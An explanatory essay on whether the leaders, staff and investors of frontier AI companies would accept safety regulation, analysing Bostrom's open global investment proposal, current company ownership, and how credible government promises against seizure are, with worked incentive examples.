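# Would AI company leaders, staff and investors accept safety-oriented governance? Shared ownership and the evidence on incentives

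## What is incentive compatibility, and what do AI leaders, staff and investors have at stake?

In economics, an arrangement is incentive compatible if each party does best for itself by joining and following the rules. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972 while studying how to design institutions for people who have private information and pursue their own interests. He later shared a Nobel prize for this line of work.

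Incentive compatibility matters for AI governance because a small number of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to follow the rules. In December 2026 the main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A safety regime would set binding rules on how they train, test and release frontier models, and give someone the power to enforce them. The companies' present leaders, staff and investors (the incumbents) have enough money and influence to delay or stop such a regime. Some proposals try to win them over by opening up ownership, for instance through public share sales or government stakes. Supporters usually claim both that the companies would accept the arrangement and that they would behave more safely under it, but these claims need separate evidence.

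### The acceptance condition and the compliance condition

Write U for everything a party expects to get out of a situation, counting money but also control and anything else it cares about. A party will agree to an arrangement if it expects to be at least as well off inside as outside. This is the acceptance condition, which economists call the participation constraint:

U(join) ≥ U(stay out)

"Stay out" means whatever the party expects to happen if it refuses, which might be a harsher law two years later rather than things carrying on as they are.

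Once a party is inside, a different comparison takes over. It will follow the safety rules only if that pays at least as well as evading them, and this is the compliance condition:

U(follow the rules) ≥ U(evade the rules)

Many textbooks reserve "incentive compatibility" for the compliance condition and treat participation separately. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful here because an arrangement can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Constant inspections and ruinous fines might ensure that any member would comply, but also deter everyone from joining. Everyone would sign a vague pledge with no inspectors, but it may not change what they do.

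### A worked example

The example uses four financial terms. A share is part ownership of a company, and gives its holder a claim on the profits and usually a vote. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone with a brokerage account can trade them on an exchange. Expropriation is when a state takes owners' property, either outright or through special taxes and controls that leave the owners with legal title but little of the value. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in it, such as smoke from a factory.

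Suppose the shares of an AI company would be worth 100 if the government left the company alone. The owners think there is a 10% chance that the government will confiscate their shares, so the shares are worth 90 to them. The government now offers a safety regime. Testing, delays and paperwork would cost the owners 8, but the government also gives assurances that cut the risk of confiscation to 1%. The shares would then be worth 99 less 8, or 91, which is more than 90, so the owners accept.

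In general, if V is the value of the shares, c the cost of the regime, and the risk of confiscation falls from p₀ to p₁, owners accept when

(p₀ − p₁) × V ≥ c

Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 8, so the margin is thin, and it depends on what the owners believe. Owners who put the original risk at 5% already hold shares worth 95 and will turn the regime down. Owners who distrust the government's word will also turn it down, because if they think the true risk under the regime is 3%, joining is worth 89. A state that wants acceptance on these terms has to convince owners that it is a threat without the regime but will keep its word under it, and it is hard to do both.

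Suppose one safety test accounts for 3 of the 8 that the regime costs, so the owners gain 3 by skipping it. Skipping it also causes expected harm of 50 to the public. As members of the public, the owners bear 1% of that harm, or 0.5, and the rest is an externality. They are therefore 2.5 better off if they skip the test, and without a penalty they will skip it, even though society as a whole loses 47.

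The compliance condition for this test is

g ≤ s × H + q × F

where g is the gain from skipping, s the owners' share of the harm H, q the chance that an inspector catches them, and F the penalty. With the numbers above, q × F has to reach 2.5. If inspectors catch half of all skipped tests, a fine of 5 is enough; if they catch one in ten, the fine has to be 25. Alternatively, with no penalty at all, the owners would run the test if they bore 6% of the harm instead of 1%. Some of the hopes for broad ownership rest on that last route, since owners who are a larger part of the public would bear a larger part of what the public suffers. It only works if the people who decide about the test act for all of those owners.

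Staying out is worth 90 to the owners, joining and following the rules is worth 91, and joining and skipping the test is worth 93.5. Owners who intend to cheat therefore have the strongest reason to join, so a company's enthusiasm for a regime is weak evidence that it will comply. An adequate penalty for cheating removes this problem, and owners who expect to comply still prefer joining, because they get 91 rather than 90. But if the owners must also pay more than 1 for the inspectors, they will stay out.

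### What leaders, staff and investors want, and how they can say no

The example treats owners as a single group that cares only about money. Real incumbents also care about control over the technology, a mission they believe in, and their own survival, and they differ in how much each goal matters to them.

Leaders stand to lose the most control. Anthropic's seven co-founders own a minority of its equity but have arranged to hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. A regime that protects the share price but hands the big decisions to a regulator may fail the acceptance condition for someone who wants above all to steer the technology, no matter how much money it offers them.

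A company's mission can give its leaders reasons both to accept safety rules and to resist them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A leader with that mission might welcome safety rules but might also think the mission requires staying ahead of less careful rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October version of the filing, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps in its plan for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also identifies the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will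 lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, U(join) depends heavily on who else joins, and a leader could sincerely accept a rule that binds all five companies but reject the same rule if it binds only one.

Survival differs from the other stakes because it makes the harm private. A catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the founders, and no amount of equity compensates them. In the notation above, fear of such a catastrophe raises s, but only for people who believe the danger is real and only for rules they think would reduce it.

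Leaders who want to block a proposal usually lobby against it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and testing for the largest models. OpenAI publicly opposed it, and Meta and Google also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size instead of by how people use them, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter. But the episode shows that leaders in the same industry can disagree about whether the same rules meet their acceptance condition.

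Staff can quit, and they are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. A sale of employee shares was pending, so staff had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty and belief in the company, and nobody can say which of these motives led them to do so. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, writes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the pay.

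Investors can refuse to fund an AI company, and in the autumn of 2026 some declined to fund OpenAI. In September OpenAI sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. By early November it had cut the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Japanese group SoftBank, which had put about $65 billion into OpenAI by then, was discussing a contribution of only a few hundred million dollars. At the start of December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, and *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that not one wealthy client had shown interest.

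These investors were balking at the price and OpenAI's need for cash, not at safety rules. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, connects the cuts to a wider sell-off in AI shares. The episode shows that investors can put financial pressure on a frontier company, but not whether they would do so to resist or demand a safety regime. They also have less leverage after a public listing. When a shareholder who dislikes a policy sells to another investor, the company keeps the money it originally raised.

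### Who owns the frontier companies in December 2026

Anthropic has the best-documented ownership, because it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Its closing notice reports that the public offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale, for a total of $119.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. News stories from the first day give $81.3 billion for the public offering because the banks running the sale had not yet used their option to buy extra shares. Even that figure beat the previous record, the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

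Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and implied a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A fully diluted valuation includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and lenders have the right to acquire. Counting only existing shares, the company was worth around $1.1 trillion on its second day of trading, when the price fell to about $85 from a first-day close of $97.17. That 12% drop took less than a day and was larger than the 8% loss to owners under the hypothetical regime above.

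Anthropic's largest outside owners are Amazon and Google. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, before a slight dilution from the banks' extra shares. Together the two stakes were worth about $316 billion at the second-day price, more than twice the roughly $142 billion held by the seven founders, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Amazon also lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for notes that convert into shares at about $2 or $5 each, and it has converted only some of them. Converting the rest would have raised its stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), which calculated the figure from the terms disclosed just before the sale. No venture capital firm owns more than 5%.

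Several of these owners are also Anthropic's suppliers. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought the rest. Zinner points out that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and that Anthropic has committed to roughly $900 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A rule that slowed the training of larger models would therefore hurt both a supplier's sales and the value of its shares in Anthropic. A chipmaker with a small stake and large orders might well reject a regime that protects the share price, even if an investor who sells nothing to Anthropic might accept it.

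Each founder holds about $20 billion of stock and sold around $280 million in the offering. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledge isn't legally binding. A founder who honours it would keep about $4 billion, and would presumably still care how much the other $16 billion could buy for the causes that receive it.

Together, the staff own more than the founders do. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the registration documents that employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price (on average $2.91), plus other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. Fore estimates the total at $232 billion, which is about two and a half times what the public paid for its shares in the offering and roughly $44 million for each of the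 5,300 employees. Early employees hold far more than recent ones, so the average is somewhat misleading. At least 400 early hires by one estimate, and 600 by another, have $100 million or more, and up to 2,800 people have over $10 million. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. For now, most of their wealth therefore depends on the company's value.

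For a company worth $1.1 trillion, each percentage point reduction in the risk of expropriation is worth about $11 billion to the shareholders as a group, about $200 million to a founder and about $440,000 to an employee with the average holding. A government can therefore offer something valuable to incumbents who think the risk is real by reducing it, without spending any money, but the offer is worth nothing to those who think the risk is negligible, however large the company grows.

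OpenAI's ownership is less clear. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, gives 26% to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and 27% to Microsoft. Those percentages date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, and a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 has probably diluted them. The foundation's equity and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). There is little information on what staff hold, but in October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

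OpenAI filed for an IPO in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026) but has not listed. In September, Altman told *Fortune* that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December, OpenAI had moved its expected IPO date to the first half of 2027.

Anyone with a brokerage account can invest in the other three companies, but only by buying shares in a larger business. Google, now Alphabet, has traded publicly since 2004 and Meta since 2012, and both are mainly advertising businesses that also run frontier AI laboratories. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, so anyone investing in xAI must also invest in rockets and satellites. In all three companies, the founders hold a much larger percentage of the votes than of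 the shares.

Many of the big owners of AI companies hold stakes in several rivals. Alphabet runs its own frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, and owns more than an eighth of Anthropic. Microsoft is among OpenAI's largest shareholders and bought Anthropic stock in November. Nvidia and Amazon, which both hold stakes in Anthropic, announced investments of up to $30 billion and $50 billion in OpenAI in early 2026. Coatue, an American fund that has backed OpenAI for years, co-led Anthropic's private funding round that February, and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates, has money in both. Ordinary savers whose funds track the American stock market also own Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia together, without having chosen to. An owner of several competitors has less to gain from any one of them winning, so it might object less to rules that bind them all.

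### How close this is to wide investability

Wide investability means that many people, funds and states, at home and abroad, can buy shares in frontier AI companies. The United States mostly meets this condition if "can buy" is taken literally. Four of the five companies trade on public exchanges, two of them only since June 2026, and foreign investors can buy their shares. Foreign states already have money in the companies, including OpenAI, the only one not publicly listed. 金融界 reports that a group of investors from the Emirates, including MGX, was likely to be the largest contributor to OpenAI's current funding round.

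The 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's public offering equal less than 9% of its existing stock, based on the share count implied by the first-day closing price and market value, and about 6% on the fully diluted count. More shares will reach the market as employees and early investors sell. Until then, the company belongs mainly to its founders, staff, early backers and two large technology companies. Buyers on the public market are also unrepresentative of the public. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, according to Federal Reserve figures, and billions of people elsewhere own none. In the terms of the worked example, the owners' share of any global harm is therefore probably still close to 1%.

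Shares sold to the public also give their holders little control. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one is offered to the public, and that class as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote.

None of these listings required a company to accept a safety regime. Anthropic and SpaceX sold shares to raise capital, and their founders and staff gained a market for their stock. Permission to sell shares therefore gives governments little bargaining power, at least with companies that have already listed. The incumbents still lack an assurance that a state will not take the company once it becomes valuable or dangerous enough. Open global investment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal for companies open to a wide range of investors to build artificial general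 intelligence under government rules, depends heavily on providing that assurance.

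## How would open global investment work, and why might the companies accept it?

Under open global investment (OGI), private companies would develop AGI, people and states all over the world could buy shares in them, and a government would set the safety rules. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, presents it as an alternative to a project run by one government or by an international body. He regards the present situation as an imperfect version of OGI, so supporting OGI would mostly mean going a little further in the present direction and resisting proposals that lead away from it, above all nationalising the companies. He has no great confidence in the model and mainly wants people to be able to compare it with the others.

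### One company or several

In one version, OGI-N, several companies compete to build AGI, much as they do now. In OGI-1, a single company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, takes the lead with help from governments. They could give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive competition law so it can buy them.

Bostrom doesn't choose between the two, because he thinks the choice depends on which danger matters most. If AGI is just another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. If the main danger is a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, the leading developer may need to stop and test its safeguards, which is hard to do with a less careful rival close behind.

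His most detailed example is an American AGI Corp that sells shares on the public market. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and Class C shares a thousand. The company might sell Class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, or reserve Class C for founders and other key parties. Holders of all three classes would share in the profits. Foreign states, including rivals of the United States, could also buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The United States could then offer the right to buy Class C shares in negotiations, for instance to win other countries' support for restrictions on chip exports.

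The vote numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be. But thousand-vote shares dominate under almost any split, as this hypothetical one shows:

| Class | Votes per share | Percentage of all shares | Percentage of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

Owners of 1% of the stock would control this company. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. He would presumably want a different split, but founders might not.

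The model combines shared ownership with rules set by the host government. The government could block the release of products it considers unsafe, halt the development of more advanced models until they meet certain standards, and insist on vetting technical staff to prevent espionage. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom leaves the content of the safety rules outside the scope of his paper. This is a large gap, because whether companies would accept the model depends partly on how burdensome the rules are.

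### How wide ownership is supposed to protect the companies

Bostrom's central argument runs from share ownership to political support:

1. Governments allow and encourage wide share sales, and politicians, wealthy families, investment funds and foreign states buy in.
2. These owners now stand to lose money if a state seizes the company or taxes away its profits.
3. They use their influence against any proposal to do so, which makes it less likely to succeed.
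4. The incumbents fear seizure less, and so have more reason to accept the arrangement and the rules that come with it.
5. Elites in rival countries share in the profits and votes of the leading company. They lose less if it wins, and have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

He compares this to how multinational companies building expensive infrastructure in a country with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local business families as co-investors. A family that owns a tenth of a mine will fight hard to keep its stake. But most stakes in a company with millions of shareholders are far smaller. A senator with $2 million in index funds, 3% of it in AGI Corp, would lose at most $60,000 from a seizure, and the popularity gained by voting for one might easily be worth more to them. The mechanism is more plausible for state investment funds, big asset managers and rich political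 donors, because they have both a lot of money at stake and access to officials.

Shareholders also have little financial reason to fight a government seizure if they are paid the full market price, because they lose little or nothing. Wide ownership should therefore protect a company better against confiscation than against a takeover at full market price. A founder who cares mainly about control would lose it in either case.

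Bostrom thinks AGI companies will need political allies more than defence contractors do. Lockheed Martin and Boeing are privately owned, although the US government controls them closely as their main customer and through security clearances and priority orders. They have kept their independence by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would be a more tempting target because it might earn enormous profits with few workers while the public blames it for unemployment.

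The argument is weakest on how rival countries would respond. Bostrom concedes that the chance to own shares is certainly not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own AGI projects. It might make those projects a bit less urgent or smaller, and it could be decisive if everyone came to see the race itself as extremely dangerous. But a rival state has a reason to keep going, because the host government can restrict exports of the best AI. A shareholder country might therefore collect its dividends and still lose its military position.

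Rivals may also be unable to buy a meaningful stake. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes how American export controls, limits on investment in China, security reviews of foreign investment and Chinese counter-restrictions would block almost any joint research between the two countries. Buying a few listed shares is much easier than running a joint laboratory, but a Chinese purchase of 20% of an American AGI company would face the same security reviews, and approval seems very unlikely. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries with strained relations with the United States might need special waivers.

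### Promises, treaties and kill switches

Wide ownership is one of several assurances that Bostrom proposes for investors. In the simplest, officials would express support for the company and repeat their promises periodically, while the company lobbied against nationalisation. Governments could also write the promises into laws and treaties. The company could place some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms do to protect themselves against unstable governments.

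Other measures are physical. AGI Corp could spread its data centres across several countries and keep copies of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad, so that no single government could capture everything. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the United States. For example, nine countries could each send a regular signed message, and the data centres would run only while at least four messages arrived. At least six countries would then have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. They would do this if the United States broke its promises to shareholders.

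The physical measures depend least on trust but are the hardest for the host to accept. The American government would have to let foreign states hold a switch for data centres on its own soil, which it may by then consider vital to its defence. Copies of the weights abroad would create more opportunities for theft, so Bostrom wants to disperse data centres only as far as security allows. Pledges are easy and quick to make, but a later government can drop them just as quickly.

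So far the US government hasn't offered even the pledges. In October 2026 President Trump told *TIME* that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and threatened penalties for rogue AI agents (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Buying shares at the market price is consistent with OGI, and Bostrom lists share purchases among the ways a host could help. But owners would want an assurance mainly so that they know the terms, and Trump's comment, "I might. Maybe I could do that", gives them little idea of those.

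### What leaders, staff and investors would keep and give up

Bostrom writes that OGI may suit the leaders, staff and investors of AI companies better than a nationalised project, and that they would plausibly prefer it to a new international one too. He gives reasons, but no interviews, surveys or estimates of what each group would gain. He also compares OGI only with alternatives that incumbents would probably dislike. If he is right, a founder who expects nationalisation would accept OGI, because staying out would mean losing the company. But a founder who expects the government to leave the company alone will compare OGI with staying independent.

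In *Open Global Investment*, a review for the website AISafety.info, Algon (2025) estimates how open incumbents would be to each model. Algon rates the status quo "high", OGI-N "medium-high", OGI-1 "medium", and national and international government projects "low". These ratings are informed guesses, since Algon used Bostrom's stated opinions and filled in the rest, but the order seems right.

An appendix to Bostrom's paper, on why OpenAI, Anthropic and others were still private in mid-2025, gives a better idea of what incumbents might object to. The paperwork of a public listing might cost a very large company $100 million a year, which he dismisses as insignificant. That is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its offering. He takes other drawbacks more seriously. A listed company has to disclose information that helps its competitors, and it faces more lawsuits, more scrutiny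 from regulators and pressure from activist investors. Founders may lose control as they sell shares. They would also have to justify unusual decisions to Wall Street. Bostrom imagines a chief executive explaining on an earnings call that the company gave up billions because of a 40% chance that its AI models were conscious.

He suggested ways around these problems, including special share classes, public benefit status, a listed fund that holds part of a private company, and a listing overseas. The companies have since tested some of them. Anthropic (2026) filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1 and went public in November with public benefit status and its founders holding a majority of the general vote.

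Leaders, then, can sell shares widely without losing control. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can together even overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the company's board. The worry about Wall Street looks better founded. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wrote its prospectus to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. However, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of risks, including catastrophe for humanity, in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk because investors can sue over omissions, so the length of the warnings is weak evidence of how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety.

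The main thing leaders would give up under OGI is independence from the government. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very fast, ordinary regulation will be too slow and officials will need to work unusually closely with the company. He mentions regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, and at the extreme a public-private partnership. A founder could therefore keep all their voting power and still lose control of important decisions.

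Bostrom says very little about staff, although they can block a plan by leaving. They would keep their shares, which a public listing would make easier to sell. They would also gain whistleblower protections, which Bostrom counts as a drawback of listing because they can be a nuisance to a chief executive, but which can be valuable to an engineer with a safety concern. Government vetting would be a burden on staff, especially the many researchers who are not American citizens.

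Investors would get a market to sell in and, if the promises are credible, a lower risk of seizure. In return, they would lose any profits the safety rules cost them. Some might also dislike a company that is allowed to put its mission above profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. They may have done so, but the shares still sold above the planned price range.

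Bostrom also predicted that few private investors would have enough money once frontier companies needed hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's difficulties this autumn fit that prediction. Most of the companies have now accepted much of the ownership half of OGI for their own reasons, but this doesn't show whether they would accept the rules.

Another problem with OGI-1 is that four of the five main American companies would have to give way to AGI Corp. Their shareholders might be content with a good price, but their leaders would lose their say over the technology. Each founder may support the plan before the government chooses a company, believing their own will win, but the four who lose would then have a reason to fight it.

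### Would OGI be more equal than a national project?

Bostrom argues that OGI would spread wealth and influence more evenly worldwide than an AGI project owned by the US government would. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for the government project.

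To get the figure of 0.96, imagine lining up everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest and plotting what fraction of the total they have accumulated so far. If B is the area under this curve, then

G = 1 − 2B

Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population. Bostrom assumes that they own equal shares of the national project and that nobody else owns any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has an area of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so G is 1 − 2 × 0.021, or about 0.96.

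Bostrom's estimate of inequality in share ownership is rougher. He starts with the Gini coefficient for global wealth, about 0.89, and raises it slightly because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% hold 54% of listed shares but around 35% of all wealth. He then assumes that ownership of AGI companies would be distributed like ownership of shares in general.

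That assumption is generous. If a fraction f of the world's people own everything, G can't be lower than 1 − f, so a G of 0.90 to 0.92 requires at least 8% to 10% of humanity, about 650 to 820 million people, to own a part. That many people could own some of the world's shares if pension savings count, but it's a lot for one American company in which the founders, staff and two technology firms hold such large blocks.

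The comparison looks worse for OGI if the question is influence. Anthropic's seven founders have 50.1% of the general vote. Even if people owned the remaining 49.9% in the same pattern as shares worldwide, the coefficient for votes would be

G = 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955

which is practically the same as for the national project. A company with widely spread votes would do better. The national figure is also flattering, as Bostrom points out, because it gives every American an equal say. During the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, only a handful of members of Congress knew that it existed.

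Bostrom also argues that governments in many countries would tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares, and that competition under OGI-N would pass some of the gains to customers. Both would make OGI more equal than the coefficient suggests, although tax on the companies' own profits would go mainly to the United States. He warns that a public that feels left out may turn against AGI companies, which is one reason he recommends that states and pension funds hold some of the shares. An unequal distribution is therefore unfair and also weakens the protection against seizure.

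### Does the plan reward people for raising risk?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, objects that OGI would reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies for having increased the risk of human extinction. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of about $1 billion to avoid contributing to that risk. Those who accepted now own part of a company worth around a thousand times as much, and OGI would give them more assurance that they can keep their stakes.

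According to Algon's summary, Bostrom replied that society doesn't currently tax people for increasing existential risk, and that it might be bad to punish them retroactively for responding to the incentives that existed. He thinks moral praise and blame are better tools. Governments could also raise taxes on extreme gains under OGI, as long as the rates don't approach 100%. His example is an extra 10% tax on gains above a trillion dollars.

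This is a reasonable answer about the past. Confiscating Anthropic's founders' shares now wouldn't undo anything they did, and it would show everyone else that the government breaks its promises. But Dai's objection also applies to the future. In the worked example, the government's assurances raised the expected value of the shares from 90 to 99, before the cost of the rules. They would also raise the expected payoff from starting or funding another AGI company by a tenth, so more people would do it. OGI-1 would add an incentive to be in front when the government picks a winner, so it could make the race worse before ending it.

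A tax announced in advance would address part of this without punishing anyone retroactively. It would have to be much larger than Bostrom's example to change anyone's decision, because almost no individual will ever gain a trillion dollars. But a larger tax would make OGI less attractive to the incumbents whose support it is meant to win.

### Can a government bind its successors?

OGI depends on promises that must hold for years, through elections and possibly through the most dangerous period of AI development. But Congress can repeal any law an earlier Congress passed. One of the main criticisms Algon lists is that even the United States may be unable to make such commitments credible.

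Treaties don't solve the problem. In an appendix added in August 2025, Bostrom recalls that Roosevelt promised Churchill full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation with the McMahon Act in 1946, once the bomb worked. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux Nation by treaty, but took them within a decade, after gold was found there. American courts will follow a later law over an earlier treaty if Congress clearly meant to override the treaty.

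Bostrom therefore puts more trust in ordinary property rights. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it too. A simple majority in Congress can't repeal it. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the government's cancellation of gold clauses in contracts during the Depression, the property that Japanese Americans lost when the government interned them in the Second World War, and freezes of foreigners' assets during security crises. He takes their rarity as a sign that the protection is strong. But none of those cases involved a company about to produce AGI, so past restraint may be a poor guide to how a government would treat one. The Black Hills may be a closer precedent, since the temptation was large and the compensation came 104 years later.

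Compensation also protects investors better than it protects leaders. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Fifth Amendment governs what the government must pay for a seizure but hardly limits what it may take. If a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, all with equal votes, the government could buy out everyone for $200 million or take control with 51% for $102 million. Anthropic has separated votes from profits much further. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders each hold their power through one special share with no claim on profits. A government that seized just these two shares would control the company, and might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then hoping for.

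Porcaro admits that courts might reject such a novel manoeuvre, that engineers could leave, and that it may be unlikely any time soon. But the same reasoning applies to Bostrom's share classes. With the split in the table above, about 0.6% of the stock would carry a majority of the votes. In a company worth $1.1 trillion, those shares would cost roughly $6.5 billion, plus whatever a court adds for the value of control. Founders who keep the votes to protect themselves from investors therefore make their company cheaper to seize. Ordinary shareholders might keep their profits throughout, so they would have less reason to defend the founders.

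A government can also do a company great harm without taking any property, and a pledge against nationalisation would not prevent that. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of them, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court found this to be unlawful retaliation in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warns in its prospectus of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety.

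Bostrom has replied that doubts about commitment affect how likely OGI is, not how desirable it is. This concedes quite a lot, because the argument for OGI relies so heavily on feasibility. He also notes that investors still want American government bonds, which suggests that they trust the country's financial commitments. But bond prices reflect whether the United States will repay its debts, and are weak evidence of how it would treat a single company with a decisive technology. The demand for Anthropic's shares is more relevant. Investors bought them after reading about the Pentagon dispute, so they presumably thought the risk of uncompensated seizure was small or already reflected in the price.

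The assurances in OGI add little if existing law already protects the companies' property rights. If the government is likely to ignore those rights when the stakes are high enough, it is hard to see why it would respect a pledge. The assurances are worth most to incumbents who consider this risk serious but think that a public promise, a treaty or a data centre in another country would noticeably reduce it.

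### Would strict safety rules cost OGI its support?

Bostrom recommends OGI partly because incumbents would find it agreeable. He also says it is compatible with strong government oversight, including a halt in development. But critics have pointed out that incumbents might oppose a version of OGI with rules strict enough to matter.

The acceptance condition from the worked example limits how strict the rules can be, because their cost as a percentage of the company's value cannot exceed the fall in the risk of seizure in percentage points. With the fall from 10% to 1%, the limit is 9%. Suppose the regulator halts development for a year, this delays all of the company's profits by a year, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year. The halt then costs them 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1% of the company's value. Owners who care only about money would narrowly refuse it, and they would certainly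 refuse a two-year halt, which costs 17%.

Testing requirements and security standards would presumably cost much less and could pass, so the objection doesn't show that OGI would be ineffective. It does suggest that financial assurances alone can't pay for the long pauses that people most worried about AI consider necessary.

Bostrom answers that incumbents would still mind OGI less than having the government shut down their companies, nationalise them or outcompete them with its own project. That is true, and it raises the limit on what owners would accept. Owners who saw a 40% chance of confiscation would put up with rules that cost a third of the company's value. But they would then be accepting the rules because of the threat, which wide ownership weakens. Each new group of influential shareholders makes confiscation politically harder, whether or not the company has accepted any rules.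 A government that wants to trade assurances for safety rules should therefore agree the rules before ownership spreads, but the United States has so far let ownership spread first.

He also describes OGI as a dual veto. Under a national project, the government alone decides whether to build or release a system. Under OGI, both the company and the host government must agree, so either can stop a dangerous system. If each would block a dangerous release half the time, and they judge independently, it goes ahead 25% of the time instead of 50%.

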